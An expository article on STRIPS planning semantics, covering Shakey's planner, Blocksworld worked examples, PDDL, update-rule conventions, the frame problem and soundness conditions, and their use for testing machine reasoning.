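# STRIPS action semantics as a test bed for machine reasoning

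## What STRIPS is and where it came from

STRIPS is a formal language for describing a small world and the actions that can change it. A STRIPS description lists the facts that hold at some moment and, for each action, the facts it requires, makes true and makes false. From these lists a program can work out which facts will hold after any sequence of actions. The name is short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote around 1970 to plan the movements of a robot. Their way of describing actions remained in use after the program and became the common core of the languages researchers still use to write problems in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal.

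More recently, researchers have also used STRIPS to test machine reasoning. Every question about a STRIPS world has a right answer that a program can compute, so they can check the answers of language models and of neural networks trained only on sequences of actions. They might ask whether the robot hand can pick up a certain block now, or what is on the table after four moves. A person with a pencil can answer both by keeping careful track of what each move changes.

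### A planner for Shakey

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the AI laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) put much of its effort into a single mobile robot, a cart the size of a small refrigerator. It sensed its surroundings through a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and it could roll between rooms and push large boxes. The team called it Shakey because the camera shook badly when the cart moved (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993, *STRIPS, a retrospective*). Shakey needed a program that could take a goal, such as putting three boxes side by side, and find the moves to achieve it.

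Their colleague Cordell Green had already tried to generate plans using only logic. In his system, every statement was labeled with the state of the world in which it held, and an action was an axiom linking one state to the next. The system treated the goal as a theorem to prove, such as "there exists a state in which box B is at place b", and could read the actions that led to that state from the proof.

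The approach was elegant and it bogged down quickly. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, a technical note that they circulated while the new program was still half built, blamed two things. Green's theorem prover was running two different searches as if they were one: a search for a route through the possible states of the world, and a search for proofs about what holds in any one of them. Worse, Green had to supply axioms for everything that an action leaves alone, for instance that boxes stay where they are when the robot rolls across the room. (Logicians call this the frame problem.)

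Fikes and Nilsson responded by taking actions out of the logic. Each state of the world became a separate collection of formulas, and the theorem prover worked inside only one collection at a time. To apply an action, the program deleted some formulas, added others and left the rest unchanged. Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that they were frustrated by the technical difficulties and needed a planner that worked. They called the representation "ad hoc", but also judged it to be arguably the project's main technical contribution.

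By the following year they had a version running in Lisp on a PDP-10 computer. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe its input as a world model, which is the collection of formulas describing the starting situation; a set of operators, their word for actions as the planner represents them; and a formula stating the goal. The output was a sequence of operators. A typical operator is push(k, m, n), in which the robot pushes object k from place m to place n. Its precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. Its "delete list" holds those two facts, and its "add list" holds the facts that replace them, that the robot and the object are both at n.

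The formulas could be any in first-order logic, the logic with "for all" and "there exists". A world model might contain general rules, such as that an object in one place is not also in a different place, as well as plain facts such as "box 2 is at c". Preconditions and goals were also formulas, so the program had to prove them from the model rather than simply look them up. It used a theorem prover named QA3.5.

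When a proof failed, the program used the failure to find a relevant operator. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) give an example in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. The robot is in room R1, a box is in the next room, R2, and the goal is to have a box in R1. The goal can't be proved from the starting model, but the proof could continue if the model contained the fact that the box is in R1. The program therefore searches for an operator whose add list supplies that fact and finds the one for pushing a box through a door. That operator requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, so this becomes a new subgoal. The operator for going through a door would achieve it and can be applied immediately. The finished plan is to go through door D1 into R2 and push the box back through D1. Working backwards from a gap like this is called means-ends analysis, and Fikes and Nilsson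 took it from an earlier program, the General Problem Solver.

In the 1971 paper they set the program three tasks in a plan of four rooms and a corridor:

| Task | Actions in the plan | Total time (seconds) | Time spent proving theorems (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a light switch | 6 | 113.1 | 83.0 |
| Push three boxes together | 4 | 66.0 | 49.6 |
| Go to a spot in another room | 5 | 123.0 | 104.9 |

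Logical deduction still took most of the program's running time, even though STRIPS used it only within single states. In the light-switch problem, the robot has to stand on a box to reach the switch. The program's plan is correct but not the shortest, because the robot goes to the box, climbs up, climbs down, pushes the box to the switch and climbs up again. The real Shakey could not have carried out the plan, since it could neither climb boxes nor work a light switch.

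### The language today, with three blocks

The language researchers now call STRIPS is much simpler than the one the 1971 program accepted. It needs no theorem prover and doesn't allow arbitrary formulas. A state is the set of atoms that are true at that moment, where an atom is a basic fact that is either true or false. A program checks a precondition by looking for the atom in the set, and any atom missing from the set counts as false.

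A set of atoms can express much less than a 1971 world model, which could include the statement that a box is in room 1 or room 2 without specifying which. In exchange, checking a fact becomes a quick lookup that always gives an answer, whereas the original planner might spend a long time on a proof without finishing it.

The usual illustration is Blocksworld, a table with blocks on it and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. In a three-block example, C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

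The blocks A, B and C are the objects. A predicate is a property or relation with slots for objects, and an atom is a predicate with its slots filled. Blocksworld has five predicates:

| Predicate | Meaning | Atoms for three blocks | Number | True at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on(x,y) | x sits directly on y | on(A,B), on(A,C), on(B,A), on(B,C), on(C,A), on(C,B) | 6 | on(C,A) |
| ontable(x) | x sits on the table | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C) | 3 | ontable(A), ontable(B) |
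| clear(x) | x has nothing on it and is not in the hand | clear(A), clear(B), clear(C) | 3 | clear(B), clear(C) |
| holding(x) | the hand is holding x | holding(A), holding(B), holding(C) | 3 | none |
| handempty | the hand is holding nothing | handempty | 1 | handempty |

That makes 16 atoms, leaving out the absurd case of a block on itself, and six of them are true at the start.

Since each of the 16 atoms can be in the set or out of it, the language allows 2^16 = 65,536 states. Only 22 of them are physically possible with three blocks and a hand, 13 with the hand empty and 9 with the hand holding a block. The language has no rule against the other 65,514, such as a state in which A is on B while B is on A. No sequence of actions reaches them, because the starting state is physically possible and whoever wrote the actions made sure that none leads from a possible state to an impossible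 one.

An action schema describes an action in general, with variables in place of objects. Blocksworld has four: pick-up(x) takes block x off the table, put-down(x) returns it there, stack(x,y) places x, the block in the hand, on y, and unstack(x,y) lifts x off y. Replacing the variables with objects gives a ground action, such as stack(A,B). Three blocks give 18 ground actions, again leaving out those that pair a block with itself. Only two of the 18 are possible, or "applicable", in the starting state: picking up B and lifting C off A.

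The predicates and the action schemas together make up a domain. An instance adds the particulars, which are the objects, the initial state and the goal. The goal here consists of the two atoms on(A,B) and on(B,C), and any state that contains both of them will do. A valid plan is a sequence of ground actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that ends in such a state. The shortest one for this instance has six steps:

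1. unstack(C,A)
2. put-down(C)
3. pick-up(B)
4. stack(B,C)
5. pick-up(A)
6. stack(A,B)

In this tiny instance, which planning researchers call the Sussman anomaly, the two halves of the goal have to be worked on together. If A is cleared and put on B first, it must be taken off again before B can move, and if B is put on C first, A is buried under two blocks instead of one.

### A shared stock of problems

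For planners to compete on the same problems, they must be able to read the same files. In 1998 a committee under Drew McDermott of Yale University produced a standard format for a planning contest to be held that year, the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, the manual for the format, wanted it to express the "physics" of a domain and nothing else. A PDDL file therefore contains no hints about which actions are good for which goals, and each planner has to find its own way. In PDDL the three-block instance looks like this:

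```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects A B C - block)
  (:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
         (clear B) (clear C) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on A B) (on B C))))
```

A separate domain file holds the predicates and the action schemas. In PDDL, an action that makes on(C,A) false lists "not on(C,A)" among its effects instead of using a separate delete list. PDDL covers far more than STRIPS, including effects that depend on circumstances, and later versions added numbers, actions that take time, and preferences among plans, according to *PDDL papers* from the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS). STRIPS is still the most important part in practice. A domain that declares no special requirements is a STRIPS domain by default, and most planners support only the STRIPS subset or a small extension of it, according to Patrik Haslum's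 guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*.

The contest became the International Planning Competition, and four planners entered its STRIPS track in 1998. The organisers' account, ICAPS's *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*, shows how hard these simple worlds can be. The first round had 140 STRIPS problems, 52 of which no planner solved. Many of the plans they found had 30 or 40 steps, and some had more than 100. The domains included Logistics, which is about transporting packages; Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms; and Mystery and Mprime, which were disguised logistics problems.

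Blocksworld was added to the International Planning Competition in 2000. A public code repository has the competition's file, under the heading *Added IPC 2000 Blocks World example instances*, with the same five predicates and four action schemas as the three-block example. The smallest instance starts with four blocks on the table and asks for a single tower. The shortest plan takes six actions, and there is only one plan of that length. One of the eight-block instances needs 20 actions and has 60 different plans of that length, so comparing an answer with a single model solution is not a reliable way to mark it.

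Researchers can also make new instances of almost any size. The collection *pddl generators* has programs that produce them for dozens of domains, including Blocksworld, Logistics and Ferry, in which a ferry carries cars between places. In the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, the Blocksworld instances ranged from 5 to 500 blocks, according to the slides for *IPC 2023*.

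All of this was built for programs that search. A classical planner applies the rules in the domain file mechanically, so people don't ask whether it understands blocks when it returns a valid plan. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it about Blocksworld, so a correct answer from one might come from working through the rules, from having seen a similar problem, or, on a yes-or-no question, from luck. STRIPS worlds are also simpler than real ones, because only one action happens at a time, it takes no time, and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. When Shakey carried out a plan in a real room, Fikes and Nilsson write, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner expected, and they had to build a separate monitor to notice when a plan had gone off track. So what does solving STRIPS problems show about a system's ability to follow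 how actions change a world?

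## How an action changes a state: preconditions, add list and delete list

We need an exact rule for what each action does to a state to mark answers about a STRIPS world as right or wrong. The rule is short, but published versions differ slightly and give different answers to carelessly worded test questions.

A STRIPS problem is usually written as P = (F, A, I, G), where F is the set of all atoms, A is the set of ground actions, I is the set of atoms that are true at the start, and G is the set of atoms that must be true to reach the goal. In the three-block example, F has 16 members, A has 18, I has 6 and G has 2.

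Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, who study whether neural networks can learn such rules, define each action a by three sets of atoms from F:

- pre(a), the preconditions, which must be true before the action
- add(a), the add list, which the action makes true
- del(a), the delete list, which the action makes false

The action is applicable in a state s if every atom in pre(a) is also in s, or in symbols pre(a) ⊆ s. The usual rule for the state s' that results is:

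```
s' = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)
```

The backslash means "without" and ∪ means "together with". You can progress a state by hand by crossing out the atoms on the delete list and then writing in the atoms on the add list. Every other atom stays as it was.

In plain STRIPS, a precondition can require an atom to be present but not absent. This explains two of the Blocksworld predicates, clear and handempty, whose truth follows from which blocks are on which and what the hand is holding. An action can't require that "no block is on A", so the domain needs the atom clear(A) to represent that condition, and every action has to keep it up to date. Similarly, handempty represents the condition that the hand is holding nothing.

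A valid plan is a sequence of applicable actions that leads from the initial state I to a state s that satisfies the goal G, meaning G ⊆ s.

### The four Blocksworld schemas

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a study that asked language models for plans, gave them a Blocksworld file with these four schemas:

| Schema | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
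| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty |
| stack(x,y) | holding(x), clear(y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x,y), clear(x), handempty |
| unstack(x,y) | on(x,y), clear(x), handempty | on(x,y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |

Each action deletes exactly the facts it requires. Pick-up and put-down reverse each other, as do stack and unstack, so a planner can always undo a move.

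In Blocksworld, each action deletes all of its preconditions, but STRIPS actions in general don't have to. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) describes a domain in which an agent walks around a grid. To go up from one cell to another, the agent must be at the first cell, and the second cell must be above it. The action deletes only the agent's old position, since the grid doesn't change.

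The action pick-up(x) deletes clear(x), even though a block in the hand has nothing on top of it. This deletion helps prevent a block from being stacked on itself. The schema for stack(x,y) does not require x and y to be different blocks, so if clear(A) were still true while the hand held A, both preconditions of stack(A,A) would hold and the hand could put A on top of A. The move is impossible because no reachable state contains both holding(A) and clear(A).

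In PDDL, where "not" marks the deletions, the schema for unstack looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (clear ?y) (holding ?x)
               (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

### Six moves, step by step

The shortest plan for the three-block problem gives the following states. The starting state is on(C,A), ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(B), clear(C), handempty.

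| Step | Deleted | Added | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. unstack(C,A) | on(C,A), clear(C), handempty | holding(C), clear(A) | ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), holding(C) |
| 2. put-down(C) | holding(C) | clear(C), ontable(C), handempty | ontable(A), ontable(B), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), handempty |
| 3. pick-up(B) | clear(B), ontable(B), handempty | holding(B) | ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(C), holding(B) |
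| 4. stack(B,C) | holding(B), clear(C) | on(B,C), clear(B), handempty | on(B,C), ontable(A), ontable(C), clear(A), clear(B), handempty |
| 5. pick-up(A) | clear(A), ontable(A), handempty | holding(A) | on(B,C), ontable(C), clear(B), holding(A) |
| 6. stack(A,B) | holding(A), clear(B) | on(A,B), clear(A), handempty | on(A,B), on(B,C), ontable(C), clear(A), handempty |

The final state contains on(A,B) and on(B,C), so the plan is valid. It also contains three atoms that are not in the goal. The state varies from four to seven atoms during the plan, so a system that answers questions about it can't just swap one atom for another at each step.

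The latest action that adds or deletes an atom determines whether it is true, and if no action does, the atom keeps its value from the starting state. This makes it possible to check one atom without working out the rest of the state. In the table, step 1 deletes clear(C), step 2 adds it and step 4 deletes it again. No later action adds or deletes it, so it is false at the end. Núñez-Molina and colleagues built one of their networks around this rule. For each precondition, the network searches for the most recent action that affected the atom.

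Suppose we skip step 2 and try pick-up(B) right after lifting C off A. The preconditions of pick-up(B) are clear(B), ontable(B) and handempty. The first two are true after step 1, but the hand is still holding C, so handempty is false and pick-up(B) is not applicable.

### What happens to an impossible action

The update rule covers applicable actions only, and authors treat the other case in three ways.

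Many formal definitions leave the result of an inapplicable action undefined. These include the definitions in *PDDL2.1* (2011), in which Fox and Long extend PDDL to actions that take time; *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011), which describes a planner that can handle numbers; and *Planning and Optimization* (2025), Helmert and Röger's lecture notes from the University of Basel. Under this convention, a sequence with an inapplicable step has no final state, so it can't be a valid plan whatever its remaining steps would do. A sequence in which every step is applicable has exactly one trace.

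Other systems leave the state unchanged and continue when an action's preconditions don't hold. *PDDLGym* (2020) describes software that turns PDDL problems into environments where a learning program can try actions and observe the results. By default, an impossible action leaves the state the same, which is convenient for a learner that makes many bad attempts. Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, made a similar choice for a neural network that learns schemas from pairs of states. The network estimates the probability that the preconditions hold and multiplies the predicted changes by it, so when the probability is near zero, it predicts almost no change.

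Reiter and colleagues point out that when a transition changes nothing, a learner can't tell whether the action was impossible or whether everything it would have added was already true. Therefore, only transitions that change the state can show that the network has learned a precondition the action doesn't have.

The third option is to stop with an error, which PDDLGym also offers as a setting. Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, wrote a plan checker and proved it correct with Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. If a step is impossible, their checker returns the step number and the message "Precondition not satisfied". *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) recommends the same strictness for tests about what the characters in a story know and believe. In its method, a model translates the story into PDDL actions, and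 running those actions catches any impossible event before it corrupts the record of later states.

The three treatments can give different answers to the same question, for example about the six-step plan without step 2: unstack(C,A), pick-up(B), stack(B,C), pick-up(A), stack(A,B). The table includes a fourth case, a faulty program that applies the lists without checking preconditions.

| Treatment of an impossible action | State after the five actions | Is A on the table? | Does the goal hold? |
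|---|---|---|---|
| Result undefined | none | no answer | no answer |
| Stop with an error | none, since the program stops at pick-up(B) | no answer | no answer |
| Change nothing and go on | ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), holding(C) | yes | no |
| Apply the lists unchecked | on(A,B), on(B,C), clear(A), holding(C), handempty | no | yes |

In the third row, all four actions after the first are impossible, so they leave the state unchanged. In the fourth row, the program's final state has the hand both empty and holding C, and B resting on a block that is in the air, yet it contains both goal atoms. A scorer that checked only the goal would pass this plan, so a plan checker has to test the preconditions at every step.

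The choice between "undefined" and "no change" also affects how a program scores plans. If pick-up(A) is added before the correct six-step plan, that first action is impossible because C is on A. In PDDLGym, the state doesn't change, the remaining six moves reach the goal, and the learner receives its full reward of 1. By the definition in *PDDL2.1*, the seven-step sequence is not a valid plan.

A test has to state what happens when an action's preconditions are not met. Suppose a question lists unstack(C,A), pick-up(B) and put-down(C), and asks what the hand is holding at the end. The second action is impossible because the hand is already holding C. If impossible actions change nothing, put-down(C) still works and the hand ends up empty. If execution stops at the first impossible action, the hand is still holding C. If the result is undefined, the question has no answer. Without a stated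 convention, a language model could reason perfectly under one reading and be marked wrong under another, so its score would measure how well it guessed the writer's intended reading.

Two benchmarks avoid the problem in different ways. *ACPBench* (2024) gives its update rule for valid actions only, and asks separately which actions are possible. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) deliberately includes sequences with impossible actions, but asks which action is the first that can't be carried out, or what was true just before it. Neither answer depends on what happens after the impossible action. In the three-action example, the answers are pick-up(B) and the state after step 1.

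### Deleting first or adding first

Published versions also differ in the order of the two changes. The rule given earlier deletes first and then adds, while Núñez-Molina and colleagues add first, using s' = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a). The two orders give different results exactly when an atom is on both lists. Such an atom ends up true if deleting comes first and false if adding comes first.

For example, the action roll(m,n) moves a robot from place m to place n. It requires and deletes at(m), and it adds at(n). A planner can assign the same place to both variables, and the resulting action roll(p,p) has at(p) on both its add list and its delete list. If the deletion comes first, at(p) is removed and then restored, so the robot is still at p, as common sense suggests. If the addition comes first, it changes nothing because at(p) is already true, and the deletion then leaves the robot with no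 location.

The add and delete lists can also overlap because of a typing mistake. *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025) prints a Blocksworld file in which unstack both adds and deletes clear for the block that the hand is lifting. The added atom was presumably meant for the block underneath. After unstack(C,A), C is clear only if deletion comes first. In that case the state contains both holding(C) and clear(C), so the hand can put C on top of itself. With either order, no action in the file ever makes A clear, so the hand can never lift A and the three-block problem has no solution.

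PDDL applies deletions before additions. *PDDL2.1* defines the rule this way, and *Automated planning with ontologies under coherence update semantics (Extended Version)* (2025) states that insertion wins over deletion "by definition". *ACPBench*, Reiter and colleagues, and Jansen and colleagues use the same order in their update rules. Abdulaziz and Lammich remark that this order "seems to be agreed upon". Helmert and Röger call it "add-after-delete semantics" and describe the choice as "somewhat arbitrary", though useful in practice. One reason for it may be that deleting first makes a pointless move harmless, as in the roll(p,p) example.

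The best argument for the other order comes from Suda (2013), *Duality in STRIPS planning*. A planner can search forwards from the starting state or backwards from the goal. To step backwards over an action a, it takes the set t of atoms left to achieve, removes those that a adds, and puts in those that a requires, giving (t \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a).

Suda shows that any STRIPS problem can be converted into another in which forward search does exactly what backward search did in the original. The conversion swaps each action's preconditions with its delete list. The new start is the set of atoms missing from the old goal, and the new goal is the set of atoms missing from the old start. The new problem has a solution if and only if the original does. The conversion turns the backward formula into (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a), which adds atoms before deleting any.

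Suda admits choosing the opposite order to PDDL's for elegance. The result also holds for the PDDL order, provided that no action has an atom on both lists. Suda took 1,564 competition problems, which follow the PDDL rule, and removed from each delete list every atom that was also on the add list. This doesn't change what the actions do under the PDDL rule, because those atoms end up true anyway. Anyone who moves a PDDL file into a program with the opposite order can do the same first, and the actions will then have the same effects under either order.

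The choice can't matter when the two lists have no atom in common. Jansen and colleagues adopt a common condition that guarantees this. They assume that the effects of an action are "well-formed", meaning that an action never adds an atom that is already true or deletes one that is already false. An atom on both lists would have to be false before the action to be added and true to be deleted, which is impossible, so a well-formed action that can ever take place has no atom on both lists.

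The four Blocksworld schemas meet the condition in every reachable state, and the six states in the worked plan are the same whichever list is applied first. The papers by Jansen and colleagues and by Núñez-Molina and colleagues apply the lists in opposite orders, although they appeared about a month apart and share an author, Hector Geffner.

Some programs instead avoid the problem by never assigning the same object to two variables of one action. Reiter and colleagues make this assumption, which rules out roll(p,p) and stack(C,C). According to *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, some planners have the same restriction, which can make a planning problem unsolvable if the domain's writer relied on such an action.

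### Why unstack has to name the block underneath

A person would tell the robot to "pick up C", but STRIPS needs unstack(C,A), which also names A, the block under C. Lifting C makes A clear, so the add list must contain clear(A). An effect may mention only the action's parameters (or, in PDDL, constants, which are objects named in the domain file), so A must be a parameter. Reiter and colleagues note that this is the only reason the lower block appears in the action.

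The restriction keeps effects small. Lifting a block off another changes five atoms, whether the table has three blocks or five hundred, and the schema lists all five. But the restriction also gives actions more parameters than an agent needs to choose between them. In the grid domain, an agent can go up in only one way, but the STRIPS action needs parameters for the cell it leaves and the cell it enters. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the action needs parameters for the tile, its old place and its new one, even though "up" would be enough to identify the tile.

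In some tests, a system has to learn the rules from recorded actions. An action written as unstack(C,A) already names the block that is about to become clear, so the learner is given part of what it was supposed to work out. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026) object in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* that such records often presuppose knowledge of the domain that the system has to learn.

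Jansen and colleagues introduced a variant, STRIPS+, in which an action can omit a parameter and still mention that object in its effects, as long as the preconditions and the remaining parameters determine which object it is. For example, some versions of Blocksworld have no hand and move blocks with a single action, move(block, from, to), whose preconditions include on(block, from). A block can only be on one thing at a time, so the state determines "from", and STRIPS+ allows the shorter move(block, to). If C is on A, move(C,B) means move(C,A,B) and has the same effects, including that A becomes clear.

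The condition decides which parameters can go. In unstack(x,y) it is possible to drop y, because only one block is directly under x. It is equally possible to drop x and keep y, because only one block is directly on y. Dropping both would leave the action ambiguous whenever the table has more than one tower. For stack(x,y), the block x can go, since the hand only ever holds one block. The block y has to stay. After step 1 of the worked plan, A and B are both clear, and an instruction to stack C without saying where could mean either. Put-down needs no parameters at all. In its shortest form, the six-step plan becomes:

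1. unstack(C)
2. put-down()
3. pick-up(B)
4. stack(C)
5. pick-up(A)
6. stack(B)

Step 4 now means "put whatever you are holding on C". The plan is easier to write than the original but harder to follow, because the reader has to remember from step 3 that the hand is holding B.

STRIPS+ doesn't add new kinds of change. Jansen and colleagues define a STRIPS+ action to mean the same as the ordinary STRIPS action with the missing parameters written back in. The idea is old. The first version of PDDL had a keyword, :vars, for objects that an action uses without naming them as parameters. Gösgens and colleagues extend the approach to more of the ways people record actions. In a delivery domain, the STRIPS actions are move(c,c'), pick(o,c) and drop(o,c), where c and c' are grid cells and o is a package. A shorter record has only move(c'), pick(o) and drop(), because the agent is always in one place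 and carries at most one package. If the record also shows where the agent is and which cells are adjacent, "right" or "up" can replace move(c').

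## What an action leaves unchanged: the frame problem and when a STRIPS description is sound

Lifting C off A changes five of the 16 atoms. A STRIPS program handles the other 11 correctly by leaving them as they were. Describing the action in ordinary logic takes much more work, because the description must also imply that those 11 don't change.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into the frame problem while trying to get a program to prove that a plan would work. In their example, from *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), one person wants to telephone another. The caller has a telephone and a phone book, the other person is at home, and the plan is to look up the number and then dial it. The proof failed before the dialing step because nothing in their axioms implied that the caller still had the telephone after looking up the number, or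 that the other person was still at home. They added both facts to the axiom about looking up numbers and called the repair "quite ad hoc". They noted that with n actions and m facts that can change, they might need mn statements, each saying that a certain action does not change a certain fact. This is the frame problem, which also arose in Green's planner.

In the three-block example there are 18 ground actions and 16 atoms, which makes 288 pairs. The schemas tell us how many of these pairs are effects:

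| Schema | Ground actions | Atoms each one changes | Atoms each one leaves alone | Total effects | Total non-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| put-down(x) | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| stack(x,y) | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 66 |
| unstack(x,y) | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 66 |
| All | 18 | | | 84 | 204 |

So a logical description would need 204 statements about what does not change, such as "picking up B does not change whether C is on A", and 84 about what does. The imbalance gets much worse as the number of blocks grows. With 500 blocks, there are 500,000 ground actions and 251,001 atoms, which make about 125 billion action-atom pairs. Only about 2.5 million of those pairs are effects.

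With variables, one statement such as "picking up a block never changes what is on what" covers many cases, and 16 such statements are enough for Blocksworld with any number of blocks. Twelve of the 16 need an exception, though, as in "picking up x does not change whether y is clear, unless y is x". The list also grows whenever someone adds a predicate. If the blocks have colors, each of the four schemas needs another statement that it doesn't change any block's color. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, point out that electing a new prime minister of Canada doesn't change an object's color either. The person writing the axioms has to think of all these statements, and a reasoning program then has to search through them.

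McCarthy and Hayes themselves suggested a way around the frame problem, which was to describe an action by the facts it changes, "all others being presumed unchanged", just as an assignment in a programming language sets one variable and leaves the rest alone. They did not develop the idea in that paper, but two years later STRIPS worked on the same principle. The four Blocksworld schemas list 18 effects in total and no non-effects, because the update rule carries every unlisted atom over to the next state.

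The STRIPS update is convenient, but it isn't obvious that the formulas it produces still describe the world. Whatever follows from true axioms is true, but the update is an operation that a program performs on a collection of formulas, so it doesn't come with the same guarantee. Some researchers have found logical axioms that have the same effect as the update rule, and others have looked for the conditions under which the rule is sound.

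### The same rule as an axiom

In 1991 Raymond Reiter (not the Reiter of the 2026 paper on learning action schemas) found a compact set of axioms. He used the situation calculus, the kind of logic McCarthy and Hayes had worked in, where each changeable fact carries a label for the situation in which it holds. In Reiter's version, a situation is the history of actions so far. The situation after action a in situation s is written do(a,s), and Poss(a,s) means that a is possible in s.

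Bacchus and colleagues explain the derivation. Suppose someone has written down every way in which an action can make a fact F true and every way in which an action can make it false. Let γ⁺ be the condition that action a makes F true and γ⁻ the condition that it makes F false. F may have slots for objects, written here as x. The successor state axiom for F is then:

```
Poss(a,s) → [ F(x, do(a,s)) ↔ γ⁺(x,a,s) ∨ ( F(x,s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x,a,s) ) ]
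```

In words, if the action is possible, F is true afterwards exactly when the action made it true, or it was true before and the action didn't make it false. For on(x,y) in Blocksworld:

```
Poss(a,s) → [ on(x,y, do(a,s)) ↔ a = stack(x,y) ∨ ( on(x,y,s) ∧ a ≠ unstack(x,y) ) ]
```

Suppose the robot picks up B in the starting state. C was on A before, and pick-up(B) is a different action from unstack(C,A), so C is still on A. We get this without any statement about picking up B. The variable a stands for any action whatever, so a single axiom covers all the actions that have nothing to do with on(x,y). (The step also relies on a separate axiom that actions with different names are different actions.)

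One such axiom for each of the five predicates replaces all 204 statements, however many blocks there are. They contain the following information:

| Predicate | Actions that make it true | Actions that make it false |
|---|---|---|
| on(x,y) | stack(x,y) | unstack(x,y) |
| ontable(x) | put-down(x) | pick-up(x) |
| clear(x) | put-down(x); stack(x,y) for any y; unstack(y,x) for any y | pick-up(x); unstack(x,y) for any y; stack(y,x) for any y |
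| holding(x) | pick-up(x); unstack(x,y) for any y | put-down(x); stack(x,y) for any y |
| handempty | put-down(x) and stack(x,y) for any x, y | pick-up(x) and unstack(x,y) for any x, y |

These are the same 18 effects that the four schemas list, grouped by predicate instead of by action. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2003) describes a program that produces both versions from one description of a domain.

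The "exactly when" in the axiom needs an assumption. Knowing that stack(x,y) puts x on y doesn't rule out that some other action also puts x on y. Reiter therefore assumed that the listed causes are all the causes, so that if F changes from false to true, one of the conditions in γ⁺ must have held. This completeness assumption is implicit in STRIPS, where a program treats any effect missing from an action's lists as not happening. The misprinted Blocksworld file in which nothing ever makes A clear is therefore a valid description of a strange world, and a program cannot tell that the writer meant something else.

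Bacchus and colleagues warn that the assumption fails when a description contains general constraints, because a constraint can imply effects that aren't on any list. The usual Blocksworld file has no constraints, and its writer listed every effect by hand.

### How an update can leave a falsehood behind

The original STRIPS planner also accepted compound formulas, which join atoms with words such as "or" and "not". These cause a different problem. In *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus*, McCarthy (1985) credits Vladimir Lifschitz with observing that a STRIPS system can be "unstable", meaning that after a true statement is added to the collection, a later action can turn the collection into nonsense.

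The three blocks are enough to show it. At the start C is on A, so it is also true that C is on A or C is on B. Logically the longer statement adds nothing, since it follows from the shorter one. Suppose it is in the collection anyway, and the robot lifts C off A. The "or" statement is not on the delete list, so it survives the update, and the collection is now:

```
ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), holding(C),
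on(C,A) ∨ on(C,B)
```

The last formula is false, because C is in the robot's hand. A 1971 world model might also contain the general rule that a clear block has nothing on it. A theorem prover can deduce from this rule and the two "clear" atoms that C is on neither A nor B, which contradicts the last formula. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the planner could now prove that A is on B and B is on C, and stop after one move.

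Adding the troublesome formula to the delete list of unstack(C,A) does not help. Infinitely many formulas can be built from on(C,A), and the list would have to name every one that might become false. It would also delete some formulas that are still true, such as "C is on A or B is on the table", which holds after C leaves A because B is on the table.

### The conditions for soundness

In *On the semantics of STRIPS* (1987), Lifschitz worked out when a STRIPS description is sound. His analysis distinguishes the program's collection of formulas, M, from the actual state of the world, s. The program represents an action as a precondition, an add list and a delete list. In the world, the action is a function f from the state before it to the state after it, and f is undefined in states where the action is impossible. The notation s ⊨ φ means that formula φ is true in state s.

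| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| When the preconditions are true, the action really is possible. | If s ⊨ pre, then f(s) exists. |
| A true atom that is not on the delete list stays true. | If p is an atom, s ⊨ pre, s ⊨ p and p ∉ del, then f(s) ⊨ p. |
| Everything on the add list is true afterwards. | If s ⊨ pre and φ ∈ add, then f(s) ⊨ φ. |
| Any compound formula on the add list is true in every possible state. | If φ ∈ add and φ is not an atom, then t ⊨ φ for every state t. |
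| Everything in the starting collection M₀ is true in the starting state s₀. | If φ ∈ M₀, then s₀ ⊨ φ. |
| Any compound formula in the starting collection is true in every possible state. | If φ ∈ M₀ and φ is not an atom, then t ⊨ φ for every state t. |

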